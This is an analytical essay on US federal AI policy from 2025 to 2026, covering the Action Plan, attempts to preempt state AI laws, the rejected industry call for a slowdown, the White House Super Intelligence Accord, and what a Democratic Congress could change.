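### The January 2025 order and the Action Plan

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on the day he took office. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim, and gave a group of advisers, including David Sacks, 180 days to write a plan.

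Sacks, Michael Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, with the tagline "Winning the Race". Some of its more than 90 recommendations are libertarian, such as finding and repealing federal rules that slow AI down. Others need an active government, such as opening federal land to data centres and organising exports of American chips and models. The Plan offers these exports to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Phenomenal World). It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls, research into how models work, and government tests of frontier models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons.

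A coalition of labour, consumer and civil rights groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and complained that technology and oil lobbyists were writing the rules. China hawks liked much of the official Plan but objected to the administration's announcement a week earlier that Nvidia would resume selling H20 chips to China.

Government testing later became more important than the rhetoric about an AI race had suggested. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department runs the reviews and has examined leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

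Nationalist belief explains the text of the Plan best. A consistent libertarian wouldn't want officials to organise exports, and Nvidia had no reason to want the government to explore ways of tracking its chips. The Plan also didn't grant two of the industry's larger requests. OpenAI wanted Washington to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted work. Trump supported the idea in his speech that day, but the Plan doesn't mention copyright. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The Plan only recommends steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and accepts that states may pass "prudent" ones.

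However, the text doesn't show everything that access achieved. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest selling leading AI hardware to China when the administration asked for public comments in March 2025. Jensen Huang instead obtained the H20 reversal by lobbying in person. Industry may also have influenced the platform promise, despite its early date, because Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco a month before.

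Researchers could test the explanations further by comparing the Plan with the more than 10,000 public comments. Recommendations that only companies had requested, and that both hawks and libertarians opposed, would be the most revealing. Earlier drafts would show whether companies had asked for other changes in private.

### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate, with support from Sacks and much of the technology industry. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Dario Amodei. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz and then abandoned it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

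That result exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost. By November, Republican leaders were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put similar language in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state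 laws.

Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution, can override one. The administration has therefore relied on pressure:

- **Utah.** Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, wrote a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.
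- **Colorado.** The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened its end.
- **The Federal Trade Commission.** In July 2026 the agency sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's original one. EPIC disputes its power to do this.

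Other states continued to regulate AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

#### Ceiling or floor

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

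In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which limits it to very large projects. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

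After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum, so that they would override only weaker state rules. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand instead of being overridden. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to it.

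The industry's main argument for a single standard is the cost of complying with different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI. More than 90% of the saving therefore depends on a disputed assumption about how much state laws slow companies down. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

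#### Why the administration kept trying

Industry access best explains why the campaign persisted. Libertarians dislike regulation by states, but their usual concern for small companies didn't apply to Fiefia's bill, which covered only developers of very large models and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. To oppose the bill on nationalist grounds, someone would have to believe that publishing a safety plan could make America lose its lead. Dependence on investment explains even less, because the state rules that most threaten AI investment are limits on data centres, and Trump's order excluded laws on data-centre infrastructure from those his advisers could ask Congress to override.

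The order also exempted child safety, which shows that populists had some influence on it. "Industry" here means only the companies that wanted federal preemption, since Anthropic's chief executive had opposed the moratorium.

Offering the administration one strict national standard, with compulsory audits, in return for overriding state laws would be a useful test. Companies that only want uniform rules should accept, as should nationalists if the audits helped protect American models from theft. Libertarians should refuse because the standard would still be strict. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told Keith's panel that he wanted a "harmonized national approach", and his response would show whether that was his aim.

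### The rejected slowdown

Several of Amodei's rivals, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported his call of 12 September 2026 to pace AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks, by then a former AI czar, criticized the call, writing that companies frightened by their unreleased models could hold them back on their own and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suggested that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

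Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes his claim that AI "taking over the World" was a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). The same day he called Huang during a public interview, and they agreed that people were too alarmed.

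Leaders of more than 20 countries then called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him promising to watch the technology through the Justice Department but to "encourage it, not rein it in".

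#### Talks with China

At the same meeting, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the United States and China to begin a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Officials from the two countries had been discussing a channel for AI emergencies before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. According to Axios, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would create such a channel and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

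The dialogue doesn't necessarily contradict Trump's speech. A nationalist can reject rules made by an international body and still negotiate with a rival government, since his country decides what it accepts. But a channel for reporting accidents is much less than Amodei wanted, because it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

#### Nationalism or the economy

Nationalism explains Trump's language at the UN better than it explains his refusal to discuss limits. He says America is far ahead of China. If so, a joint slowdown would tend to preserve that lead, and a president who cared only about staying ahead should at least have asked whether inspectors could make China comply.

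Libertarian belief is a poor explanation for Trump's opposition to a slowdown, because he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its advanced models. Industry access doesn't easily explain his position either, as the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Trump had met Altman in Dallas only the week before. But he may have listened more to Huang and Sacks, who opposed it.

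Dependence on AI investment explains more of the facts. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September as investors considered a slower build-out. The following Saturday, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. He began his UN speech with the economy and claimed that American stock markets had hit 80 record highs in 12 months, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. Brendan Steinhauser, who wants tighter AI rules, told the Financial Times that Trump was "really worried about the financial impacts" of changing course, according to The Irish Times.

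Economic growth could slow even if companies don't cut their spending. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before. The increase of roughly $315 billion equals about 1% of American output, although some of it pays for imported chips and buildings abroad. If the companies invested the same amount in 2027, their contribution to growth would fall to about zero.

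A better test of Trump's motives would be his response to a Chinese offer of limits on AI that inspectors could check and that kept America ahead. A nationalist would have good reason to accept it, while a president worried about investment would still refuse. Records of the US–China talks could show whether either side raised such limits. It would also help to have the Treasury's estimates of what a slowdown would cost and to know when Trump saw them.

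### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

A week after the UN speech, Trump asked the companies to accept some controls after all. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company agrees to:

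1. monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make sure they don't hack other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that managers fix the problems.

The signers also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now the Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

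The third step is weaker than Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The Accord doesn't specify how much an auditor may see, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed, even if the company designed them to do too little. No signatory agreed to develop AI more slowly.

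On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The new term covers both ordinary AI systems and the far more capable ones that researchers call superintelligence. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

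#### A divided Cabinet

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump also told the force to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

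Curi reports that the Force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among frontier companies. Some conservative activists had wanted Bessent to become AI czar as a counterweight to Sacks, but Trump gave the role to Clayton.

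Sacks had left the post by August 2026, but Trump still rejected the slowdown in September. Sacks may therefore have been one of several people who agreed with Trump, rather than the main reason for the light-touch policy. His departure is a weak test of this, though, because he kept much of his influence. He still took part in the argument, and supporters of Trump's policy founded a political committee with Sacks's blessing.

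Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who co-chairs the Force, told Curi that Congress would write rules from "a static set of knowledge" and cause unintended harm. He thinks that audits and reports to company boards can rival traditional oversight because, under securities law, investors could sue a company for fraud if it misled them about its safety controls. That gives executives a reason to be honest, but it protects shareholders more directly than anyone an AI system might harm. The approach fits Clayton's background, since he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, in Trump's first term.

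On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date too.

#### Why Trump changed his tone

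The industry could easily accept the Accord, so industry access is again a strong explanation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Libertarians could also approve of companies promising to check themselves rather than obeying a government order. But neither industry access nor libertarian approval explains why Trump wanted any accord two weeks after saying that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

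The timing suggests a fifth explanation, the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. AI had become a liability for Republican candidates, and the Accord let Trump offer worried voters some action on safety without slowing investment. Bessent's concern about what a powerful hacking system could do to banks may also have contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

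The deadlines will provide better evidence. If a company misses them and the White House does nothing, the Accord was probably a way to reassure the public. If Clayton's report recommends making the audits compulsory, the officials who wanted oversight had more influence than the Accord suggests. Drafts would show whether the companies or the government wrote the four steps.

### Comparing the explanations

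The ratings below are judgements of how well each explanation accounts for what the administration did, including details it could easily have decided differently.

| Decision | Nationalist belief | Libertarian belief | Industry access | Dependence on AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 order and Action Plan | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Attempt to override state laws | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
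| Rejection of a joint slowdown | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |

The administration generally agreed when companies asked it to leave them alone, but refused when several of their leaders asked for limits. This pattern makes more sense if Trump already wanted fast development, for the economy or for national power, and was most receptive to executives who wanted the same. Access alone would not explain why he didn't listen to Altman and Amodei in September.

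Libertarian belief doesn't receive a strong rating for any decision. Many officials distrust regulation, but the administration also took a stake in Intel, demanded a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue and threatened states with the loss of federal money. Someone who objected to government power on principle would have opposed all three.

### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would then need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join all of their own members.

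Some subjects could attract that many. Committees have approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports and Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots with almost no opposition. But Republicans risk little by supporting a bill in committee, while voting to override a president of their own party openly defies him. Democrats may do better by attaching AI provisions to bills that Trump wants to sign, as supporters of chip controls have tried to do with the defence bill.

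Without Trump's agreement, Congress can't make the Accord binding, repeal his order on state laws or stop the Justice Department from suing states. It could refuse to fund the lawsuits, but Trump would have to sign that spending bill too, and a standoff could shut down the government.

Democrats can investigate on their own. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, predicts hearings and subpoenas about chip licences, the Commerce Department's testing centre, military uses of AI, and technology companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom. These investigations could produce drafts, emails and meeting records that would help to distinguish the influence of industry access on policy from that of belief. The administration would probably resist handing over some of these records.

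Democrats can also prevent a federal law that overrides state rules. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed such efforts, and a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress to prohibit them. WilmerHale therefore considers a broad federal override unlikely and expects states to write most of the rules on chatbots, deepfakes and data centres. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and new attorneys general in several states have promised to investigate how companies use AI. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

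Passing new safety rules will be harder. According to AP, lawmakers haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely House speaker, has left open the possibility of a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep their own authority over AI. The floor in Trahan's bill makes it more attractive to Democrats, but she may lose Obernolte's support over it, and she would need Republican votes in the Senate.

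Some Republicans want to work with Democrats on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and George Whitesides. Its members plan to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly when an AI system causes an incident. The law firm WilmerHale thinks that a serious cyberattack using AI could persuade Congress to pass much stricter laws. Trump could still veto them, and Congress could override him only if enough Republicans agreed.
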